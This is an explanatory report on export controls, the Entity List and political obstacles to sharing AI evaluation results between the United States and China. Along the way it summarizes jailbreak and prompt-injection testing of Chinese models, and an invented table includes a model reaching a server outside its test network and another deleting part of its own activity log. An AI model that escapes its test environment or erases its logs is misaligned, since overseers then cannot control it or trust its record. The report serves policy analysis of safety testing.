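# Legal and political barriers to exchanging AI evaluation results between the United States and China

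## What an evaluation result contains and who would exchange it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network or explaining how to make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies, universities and private firms test models built by others. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have institutions that do this work, but little of what they learn passes directly between the two countries. This is partly because of export controls, data rules and secrecy laws, and partly because of politics and the personal risks researchers face in dealing with the other side.

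In a typical test, the tester gives the model a task, some software tools and a limit on attempts or text, then records what the model does and grades the result. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American governments' testing bodies of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a way in.

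### The seven parts of a result

An evaluation result is everything such a test produces. It has seven parts: headline scores, the test method, the test questions, full transcripts, safeguard bypasses, the judgment on whether the model crossed a risk threshold, and incident warnings. Most of them appear in some form in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and test it without the developer's consent.

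The headline scores fit in one table. In ExploitBench, a public test, a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available milestones, and Mythos Preview, a model from the US developer Anthropic, reached 57.2%. CAISI also pools scores from many tests onto a single scale, on which a gain of 400 points means a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI can summarize a pooled comparison in one figure, as when it found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months.

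Nobody can interpret such a number without knowing the test method. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, in the compressed form that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Small choices still changed the scores. Leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered the mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 24% in the British and American report two weeks later, and the difference from the earlier score would matter if a threshold lay between them. The method also includes elicitation, the techniques used to get a model's best performance. To measure that, CAISI tested American models with some safeguards disabled, which an outsider could not do to a closed model without the developer's help.

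Some test questions are public, including ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws. Others are private, such as two benchmarks CAISI wrote, one made up of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks and the other of sensitive biology questions. Publication can ruin a test because a model trained on the questions will score too high. Someone who reads questions about dangerous biology may also learn which problems a weapon-maker has to solve.

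A full transcript of a run records the instructions, the commands the model issued and the responses it received. Transcripts can be very long. In the simulated network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If a model builds a working attack, the transcript contains it. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives counts and averages from the transcripts but does not include the transcripts themselves.

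A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its protections should prevent. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. It also ran an automated search, tailored to each model, for a related kind of attack that hides instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its user. Sharing a public jailbreak reveals little, but a tailored attack that still works is as useful to an attacker as to the developer who must repair the model. An attack's success rate is much less sensitive than its wording. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time.

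The judgment is a conclusion that testers draw by interpreting the other evidence. Many testers tie it to a risk threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which a developer or government should act, perhaps by adding safeguards or holding back a release. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused during ten long exploit-building tasks, and CAISI concluded that its safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when the request is not obviously malicious. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other models but did not declare that it had crossed any threshold.

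An incident warning reports that something has gone wrong or may soon go wrong. For example, a model may have broken out of its test environment, or criminals may already be using an ability that testers have only just found. A warning is more urgent than a table of scores, and the sender can often leave out the technical cause. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is for such warnings.

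### An invented example

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator in California has tested an American developer's closed model before release, under a confidentiality agreement, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has tested a Chinese model whose weights are not yet public. Both used biology and cyber tasks. The details below are invented.

| Part of the result | The US evaluator holds | The Chinese laboratory holds |
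|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | 62% on cyber tasks, 71% on biology questions | 48% on cyber tasks, 66% on biology questions |
| Test method | Ten attempts per task, safeguards off, and a prompting technique that raised the cyber score by a third | Three attempts per task, safeguards on, prompts in Chinese |
| Test questions | 200 private biology questions, some from government scientists; 50 cyber tasks | 150 private biology questions from university virologists; 40 cyber tasks |
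| Full transcripts | 4,000 runs, several with working attack code | 1,500 runs, one of which exposes an unknown flaw in widely used office software |
| Safeguard bypasses | Two phrasings that get the model to answer blocked biology questions | One phrasing that works on its own model and perhaps on others |
| Judgment on the threshold | Over the evaluator's cyber threshold, under its biology threshold | Under both of the laboratory's thresholds |
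| Incident warnings | In one run the model reached a server outside the test network | In one run the model deleted part of its own activity log |

If the two sides exchanged only the first row, each would probably conclude that the American model was the more dangerous at cyberattacks. That conclusion could be wrong, because ten attempts with the safeguards off will usually produce a higher score than three attempts with them on, and the thresholds in the sixth row may differ. Both sides need at least an outline of the second row to compare the models at all, but that row also contains the prompting technique that the US evaluator would least like to share.

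### What an exchange could achieve, and what each side fears

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that agreement on methods would let testers in one country build on results from the other. It would also make thresholds comparable, so that crossing one meant roughly the same thing in Shanghai and California. Testers who found a problem could warn the other side before a similar model there caused the same trouble. Each side could also catch problems that the other misses. The clearest example is multilingual testing, which needs people who know the languages and cultures well.

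Results from developers alone are a weak substitute. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI scored it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and that could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data.

The fears concern particular parts of a result. Bucknall and colleagues worry most about elicitation, because a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model in use. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks and was later added to the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Cyber tests may expose sensitive national-security information, and joint testing may give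 a rival privileged access to models and equipment.

For these reasons they consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than shared safety protocols or methods of verifying claims about AI systems, though they do not advise against trying. This judgment comes from reasoning about kinds of research and is not supported by a record of actual leaks. They suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That would be safer, but it would leave out the biology and cyber results, for which comparable thresholds and early warning matter most.

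Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the government talks, describes suspicion on both sides. When Chinese researchers say that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. In Beijing, close work between the US government and American developers strengthens the belief that those companies are becoming part of the national-security state. A Chinese laboratory might reasonably ask whether weaknesses it disclosed to an American tester would be used to fix models or as intelligence on a competitor.

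### Who would send and receive results

Developers hold the most information because they have the model, its internal records and usually the first test results. They also decide who else may test a closed model. What they publish varies, even within one company. Z.ai published no cyber scores of its own for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but for GLM-5.3 in August it announced both benchmark scores and a large field trial with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and several Chinese security firms. The trial found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). A developer can announce such a total in a press release, but the list of unrepaired flaws behind it is far more sensitive.

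The main public body on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The abbreviation CAISI remains more familiar.

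CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it cannot block a release. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's tasks, which include leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, assessing "adversary" systems and representing US interests abroad. The list does not include exchange with foreign testers. CAISI has still worked jointly with Britain, but a Chinese counterpart would be dealing with a body whose job includes looking for backdoors in Chinese models.

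CAISI has also been in some turmoil. According to Asia Society, the White House removed a new head of the center after four days in April 2026 over earlier work at Anthropic, and officials reportedly told the center in June to pause its public reports. Publication resumed in July. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

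China has no equivalent agency. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, is a network of existing institutions. Other governments' AI safety institutes had already formed a network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a bid to be included. Its members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a Tsinghua University institute and two think tanks with government ties.

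CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do, as Asia Society notes. An American who wanted to exchange transcripts would therefore have to approach a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA could make the introduction, but none of its leading figures has formal authority to negotiate for the Chinese government.

Universities, nonprofits and private testing firms have more freedom to choose their partners. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, including papers on AI safety. Private firms also produce results: the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

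These published tests show that the present flow is lopsided. Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model, test it and publish the scores for anyone in China to read, without any discussion between the two sides. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the strongest American models, because their weights are closed.

### Four kinds of barrier

"It isn't allowed" can mean several things. One is a legal prohibition, where the law forbids the transfer and the sender has no ordinary way to get permission. This would apply to any of the US evaluator's biology questions that were classified and to any state secrets in the Chinese laboratory's file.

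A license requirement bans a transfer unless the government permits it. The Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign organizations, imposes this requirement on sending those organizations goods, software and technology that fall under US export rules. BAAI has been on the list since 2025. Whether an evaluator needs a license to send BAAI a result therefore depends on whether the material falls under those rules, and the answer may differ for a headline score and a piece of attack code.

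Legal uncertainty arises when it is unclear what an existing rule covers. The US evaluator's prompting technique, for example, is a few sentences of ordinary English that raise a cyber score by a third. It is hard to determine whether export law treats those sentences as controlled technology, so a cautious lawyer may advise against sending them even if the law does not control them. Official guidance could remove this kind of barrier without a change in the law.

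Political deterrence is when people hold back from an exchange that the law permits because they worry about their funding, their careers or how the contact will look later. Listening to a conference talk requires no export license. Yet according to Asia Society, US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended.

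## What the US Entity List forbids and what it leaves open

The Entity List includes two organizations that matter a good deal for AI testing, the developer Zhipu (now known as Z.ai) and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). A listing requires a license only for items that fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so its legal effect is narrower than the term "blacklist", often used in news reports, suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the list, decides whether to grant a license. Americans may still talk to a listed organization, and the listing does not restrict what the organization sends to them.

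### How an organization gets on and off the list

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add an organization to the list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also has members from the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the procedure in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose an addition. The committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A majority is enough to add the organization. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the President.

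The standard of proof for listing an organization is fairly low. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* lets the committee list an organization if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The organization need not have broken export law or handled American goods. BIS can add it without advance notice or public comment, and the reasons it publishes are often only a few sentences long.

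Getting off the list is harder because the committee must agree unanimously, so a single agency can keep an organization on it. The organization must apply in writing, in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS estimates that preparing the request takes about 15 hours. The restrictions continue while the committee considers the request, and the organization cannot appeal a refusal through the ordinary process in the EAR.

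The committee does remove organizations from the list when the politics favor it. In January 2025, it removed three Indian nuclear organizations to make joint research and energy cooperation with India easier, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The committee could also narrow a Chinese entry, for instance by exempting AI safety information from the license requirement, but every agency would have to agree, as they do for a removal.

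### What needs a license

Suppose the Californian evaluator from the earlier example wants to send its test method to a listed laboratory in Beijing, such as Zhipu. The evaluator's lawyer would first ask whether the method is subject to the EAR. It may be if it is unpublished, but published information generally is not, so Zhipu can read a report on the evaluator's website.

If the material is subject to the EAR, the lawyer then looks up the laboratory's entry. Some entries cover only certain items, but those for Zhipu and BAAI cover everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary software and equipment that an American could send to most Chinese companies without a license. The regulations also contain exceptions that often let exporters skip applying for a license, but BIS withholds nearly all of them from listed organizations.

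Sending the material through someone else does not usually avoid the license requirement, which applies whenever a listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. It would probably apply, for example, if the evaluator sent controlled material to CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety network, to get it to BAAI, a member. An unlisted company that acts as a front for a listed one is probably also breaking the law.

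The evaluator can apply for a license but can't count on getting one. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) describes a "presumption of denial" as the most common review policy, which means officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Some entries carry a stricter "policy of denial".

Violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties, and BIS does pursue violators. Six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June arose from Entity List violations, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026), a short analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

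### What a listing leaves open

BIS says that a US company can have some dealings with a listed organization. The Treasury's SDN list is much stricter, so US persons generally may not deal with anyone on it. The BIS guidance covers several situations that would come up in an exchange of evaluation results.

| Contact with a listed organization | Position under the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Talking with its staff without releasing controlled software or technology | No license needed |
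| Receiving or buying something from it | BIS does not regulate imports, but a buyer should check that any American items reached the seller lawfully |
| Joint research with a listed university | No license needed for the results of fundamental research, though material that goes into the project may need one |
| Showing controlled technology or source code to one of its employees in the United States | May need a license as a deemed export |
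| Hiring someone who still works at a listed university | The university's license requirement applies to that person too |
| Hiring someone who used to work there | Allowed, with extra checks |
| Taking an intern who studies at a listed university | The university's listing does not cover the student, but rules based on nationality still apply |

The second row matters most for evaluation results. The Entity List does not prohibit BAAI from sending its scores, transcripts and test questions to California, although Chinese law might.

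The legal risk begins when the Californian evaluator replies. Asking why the Chinese testers allowed only three attempts per task reveals little. Explaining how to get a higher score from the same model shares know-how, and if that know-how is technology subject to the EAR, the evaluator has exported it to a listed organization. A listing therefore leaves it much easier for American evaluators to receive results from China than to discuss them.

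Testing a model can also mean sending test questions to its developer. CAISI avoided this with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 by running the open weights itself. A tester who typed private biology questions into Zhipu's online service would be sending them to a listed company, and would first need to know whether the questions were subject to the EAR.

Joint research looks like the most promising opening, but BIS does not treat research as fundamental if the participants restrict publication of the results or methods. A joint study of how often models refuse dangerous requests could qualify if the researchers were free to publish all of it, but probably not if they kept the jailbreaks and test questions confidential, which testers have good safety reasons to do.

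BIS also warns that "transactions of any nature" with a listed organization carry a red flag, its term for a sign of a possible violation that an exporter should look into. It recommends that US companies proceed with caution. A large AI company can pay lawyers to do the checking, but a small nonprofit may well decide that a call with BAAI isn't worth the trouble, even though the call itself needs no license.

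### Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List on January 16, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It listed ten Zhipu group companies individually, with offices in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS stated in the Federal Register that the companies advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but did not name a military customer, project or product. License applications face a presumption of denial.

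Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not materially affect its business. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which developers voluntarily promised to test their models for severe risks and publish how they would manage those risks.

CAISI and Anthropic did not need Zhipu's cooperation to test its recent models. The listing matters more when a tester wants to help fix a problem it finds. If Anthropic wanted to privately send Zhipu the exact wording of an attack that works on GLM-5.3 so that Zhipu could repair the model, it would have to determine beforehand whether that wording was technology subject to the EAR. Publishing the attack would avoid the license question, provided no other control applied, but it would also make the attack available to criminals.

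BAAI's listing took effect on March 25, 2025, two months after the Trump administration took office, so each of the last two administrations has listed one of these organizations. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS said that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired and tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernization, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes. BIS gave these reasons for the two jointly and did not specify which it believes developed the models and which the chips.

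BAAI, a nonprofit research institute, also said its listing had no factual basis and called on the US government to withdraw it. Its license applications face a presumption of denial, as Zhipu's do. BAAI's entry also has a footnote 4 designation, which extends the license requirement to certain products made outside the United States. This probably matters more for computer chips than for a test report written in California.

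BAAI is probably the more serious loss for an exchange of results. It runs FlagEval, a platform for testing AI models, and in March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists discussed which AI abilities should count as unacceptably dangerous. Its listing does not restrict the other members of CnAISDA, but an American who wants to share unpublished material with the whole network has to consider that BAAI may receive it.

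A laboratory can do real safety work and still raise a real military concern, because one that understands how to test a model for dangerous abilities may also know how to build a model for an army. The committee deals with this by restricting everything subject to the EAR, and neither entry makes an exception for safety work.

### How politics moves the list

Between 2018 and 2024, BIS added names to the Entity List every 35 days on average, by Koren and Spicher's count. It added none from October 2025, and by June 26, 2026 the gap had lasted eight months, the longest since 2008. The change followed an October 2025 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, after which the Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China.

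The Chinese developer DeepSeek seems to have benefited from this pause. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies the year before, but that the administration had held off listing them to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The case for listing DeepSeek dates back to at least 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

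*美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that, according to one of Reuters' sources, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS did not answer questions about this directly, saying only that it routinely uses many tools, including the Entity List, against bad actors.

If the report is right, the delay came after the formal process had ended. Under the procedure in BIS's regulations, a final committee decision counts as approval by all the member agencies to publish the listing. BIS must then draft the change, but the procedure sets no deadline for publishing it. A company can therefore stay off the list for political reasons after officials have formally decided to add it.

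According to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, China's foreign ministry repeated its objection to the Entity List as an abuse of export controls, but experts the newspaper consulted called the delay, if true, a positive signal.

An American evaluator may for now send DeepSeek material that it could not send to Zhipu without a license. Other controls still apply, and BIS can notify an individual exporter by letter that it needs a license for a particular recipient, even an unlisted one. The larger problem is that BIS could suddenly add DeepSeek to the list. When it listed BAAI, it gave goods already in transit about a month to arrive. A similar grace period would be little help to two teams halfway through a six-month program of shared tests.

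By November 2026, BIS was adding companies again. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes a rule that named the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users. It did not state that any diversion had happened, and the listing standard does not require actual diversion.

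One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues" against it (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). It also said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

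BIS was able to act in November without naming any company in China itself. It is hard to predict whether it will now publish the delayed Chinese listings, but the Apex case suggests that better relations between the two governments do little to protect a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

A listing normally applies only to the legal entity that BIS names. It covers branch offices, which are part of the same organization, but not separately incorporated subsidiaries or a parent company. BIS therefore had to list ten Zhipu companies individually, and its listing of Apex does not in itself restrict Alibaba.

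In September 2025, BIS tried to change this with its Affiliates rule. Any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed organizations would face the same restrictions as its owners. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed organizations could get around the old standard by creating new companies, which officials then had to add to the list one at a time. It took the 50% test from the Treasury, which has long applied one to the SDN list. Koren and Spicher cite an estimate that the rule added controls on 20,000 companies in China alone.

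Under the Affiliates rule, the shares of several listed owners count together. If Zhipu owned 30% of a model-testing company in Beijing and BAAI owned 25%, their stakes would add up to 55%, and an American would need an Entity List license to send the company an unpublished test method. Under the standard that now applies, the American would not need that license as long as the company was not passing the method on to its owners.

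The rule would also make the sender responsible for finding out who owns the recipient. Liability is strict, so an honest mistake is not a defense. If the sender knows that a listed organization has a stake in the recipient but not how large it is, the sender would have to find out, apply for a license or identify an exception before sending anything. Even a large minority stake or shared board members would count as a red flag. Companies that already screen for Treasury sanctions have systems for this, but a university research group would probably struggle to trace the ownership of a private Chinese start-up.

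The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, after the Busan meeting. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, until January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. Anyone planning an exchange for the spring of 2027 therefore cannot yet know which standard will apply.

### The Pentagon's separate list

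Chinese AI companies also appear on a Pentagon list that people easily confuse with the Entity List. Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law requires the Pentagon to list "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The broad definition covers companies with ties to the Chinese military or certain other government bodies, and companies that contribute to China's defense industry through its policy of "military-civil fusion".

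On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities to its 1260H list, including Alibaba and the search and AI company Baidu. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the list began mainly as a way to "name and shame", and that Congress has since attached restrictions to it, most of which concern federal spending. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing procurement contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From June 30, 2027, it may not buy goods or services that include those of a listed company, with an exemption for components. It also may not contract with firms that employ a listed company's lobbyists.

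None of these restrictions requires an American evaluator to get a license before sending results to Alibaba or Baidu. They matter more to evaluators who work for the Pentagon. For example, a testing firm that uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models to grade answers would have to check before the middle of 2027 whether it could still sell that service to the Pentagon, perhaps under the exemption for components.

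The list also damages companies' reputations. Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026 over its 1260H designation, which it said "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains" (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026). Alibaba has an interest in describing the harm as large. Its lawsuit may also be hard to win. WilmerHale noted in June that courts had generally deferred to the Pentagon in such cases.

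Alibaba is now on both lists, with a different legal effect in each. Neither listing requires an American to get a license before sending an unpublished test method to the parent company in Hangzhou, though the ordinary export rules still apply. If the method is subject to the EAR, sending it to Apex in Singapore requires a license, which BIS will presumably refuse.

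## When US export law controls an evaluation result

US export law has no category for AI evaluation results, so a lawyer has to check each piece of information in a result separately. The lawyer asks whether the law controls that kind of information, whether an exclusion applies, who will receive the information and whether the transfer needs a license. The answers can differ between two paragraphs of the same report.

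Whether US export law controls an evaluation result depends mostly on two sets of rules. The EAR cover items with both civilian and military uses, and under BIS's *General Prohibitions* people may export these items without a license unless the regulations specifically require one. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs, cover military items. By contrast, nearly every transfer of ITAR-controlled information to a foreigner needs the department's approval, as the lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025).

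### Technology and technical data

BIS defines "technology" as information "necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair" or similar servicing of an item. It can take any form, including a diagram, a manual or a phone call. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information outside the definition is not subject to the EAR, except for some rules about foreign boycotts.

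US export law does not control most headline scores. Knowing that a model answered 71% of a set of biology questions correctly does not enable anyone to grow a virus or operate a machine. The same is generally true of knowing that a model was judged to have crossed a risk threshold, or that it escaped its test environment, as long as the warning about the escape omits how it happened.

Whether information that counts as technology needs a license for China depends largely on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technology. The list controls technology that is "required" for developing, producing or using a listed item, according to the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*. Bloomfield and colleagues cite proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus, the 1918 strain of pandemic influenza or the poison ricin as examples. BIS uses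 the label EAR99 for anything subject to the EAR but not on the list. Americans can send most EAR99 technology to China without a license, unless the recipient is on the Entity List or the use is prohibited.

In the invented example, the evaluator could use this to argue that the prompting technique is not "necessary" for operating anything, because the model runs without it. A cautious lawyer might answer that the technique is necessary for getting the higher score. Even if the lawyer is right, the technique is probably EAR99, in which case an unlisted laboratory in Shanghai could receive it without a license, but BAAI would need one.

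Transcripts of cyber evaluations are riskier to share. The Commerce Control List covers some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, and a transcript in which a model builds a working attack may contain such technology. The rules make an exception for "vulnerability disclosure", which BIS defines as reporting a flaw to, or analyzing it with, those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". An evaluator who found an unknown flaw in office software could rely on this exception to send the transcript to the software's maker. Sending the same transcript to another model tester would be harder to justify as disclosure, because the tester cannot repair the software.

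The ITAR's counterpart to technology is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), defines this as information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation, repair, testing" or modification of military items. The definition excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and general descriptions of what a military system does. Ordinary AI test results have little to do with military items, but the ITAR also cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreigner about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might need government approval.

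An evaluator who is unsure how the rules apply can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion, or ask the State Department to decide whether the ITAR apply. BIS's answer covers only the EAR, so a report that could fall under both sets of rules may need an answer from each agency.

### Published information and fundamental research

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Releasing it on a public website, at an open conference or through a library is enough. Under the same rule, an author can also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

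An American evaluator could therefore send a Chinese co-author the draft of a joint paper, including its data, months before publication. The draft would not be subject to the EAR, so the co-author could even work at BAAI. But the exclusion would not cover a confidential appendix that they never meant to publish.

Fundamental research is a separate exclusion. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A sponsor may still review a paper before publication to check that it does not accidentally reveal the sponsor's confidential information. The exclusion could therefore still apply if an AI developer checked an evaluator's draft for trade secrets, but probably not if the developer could veto an embarrassing finding.

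Results that researchers agreed to withhold can qualify once the restriction expires or the parties remove it. For example, two laboratories might agree to keep a jailbreak confidential until the developer has fixed the model, then publish everything. While the jailbreak remained confidential, they would have to check whether sharing it required a license.

The ITAR exclude "public domain" information, but only if it is made public through listed channels such as bookstores, public libraries and research at universities. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* warns that information which counts as published under the EAR may not be in the public domain under the ITAR. The ITAR also recognize fundamental research only at "accredited institutions of higher learning" in the United States, according to University of South Florida guidance for researchers.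 A nonprofit evaluator in California could therefore do fundamental research under the EAR but not under the ITAR. Even an American university could not rely on the ITAR exclusion for fundamental research if the work were done in Shanghai.

### Information released for a technical standard

Another exclusion in the EAR could suit AI testing well. It covers technology released for a "standards-related activity", which includes developing, adopting or applying a document that sets rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". The exclusion extends to procedures for checking that a product conforms to a standard, which is similar to AI evaluation. BIS adopted the present wording in 2024, and it was still in force in August 2026.

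The definition does not require a formal standards organization, so a group of American and Chinese testers writing a common procedure for measuring how often models refuse dangerous requests might qualify. The exclusion would require them to intend to publish the standard, but not every working paper. They could therefore discuss unpublished methods while drafting it, which the ordinary exclusion for published information would not allow.

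BAAI and Zhipu could also take part in the standards work, because technology that meets the conditions is not subject to the EAR. An evaluator could explain its prompting technique to BAAI, for example, if the explanation really served the standard. A private exchange of test results between two laboratories does not become standards work just because they call it that.

The exclusion covers only less sensitive technology. It must be classified as EAR99, be on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or fall into one of a few encryption and spacecraft categories. Information on how to produce a listed pathogen does not qualify, because BIS controls it to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Testers could use the exclusion to agree on how many attempts to give a model, but not to exchange the model's dangerous answers.

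### Deemed exports and other ways of reaching China

Sending technology out of the United States by any means is an export. So is releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, by showing it or talking about it. BIS calls such a release a deemed export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". If a Chinese citizen on a work visa reads a controlled transcript at the evaluator's office in California, the evaluator has exported the transcript to China.

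The rule depends on a person's legal status, not ancestry. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence does not count as a foreign person. A Chinese-born engineer who became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, but under the ITAR every citizenship a person has held counts. An employer therefore has to know its employees' residence status and past and present citizenships before deciding who may read which material.

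Sending a password can require the same authorization as sending the file if the sender knows the password will release controlled technology. Storing properly encrypted technology abroad does not count as an export under the EAR, unless someone deliberately stores it in China.

US controls still apply to a method sent through London, because forwarding American technology from one foreign country to another is a "reexport". If British testers include an American method in their own report, the report may fall outside the EAR when controlled US technology makes up no more than 25% of its value. They would first have to file a separate report with BIS, and the value of a few paragraphs of test method would be hard to estimate. Some kinds of technology do not qualify for this allowance.

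The EAR can also apply to information that came from China, because they cover all items in the United States regardless of origin. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory sent the Californian evaluator an unpublished protocol for producing a listed virus. If the evaluator then forwarded the protocol to a second Chinese laboratory, that would be an export and could require a license.

### Licenses for China

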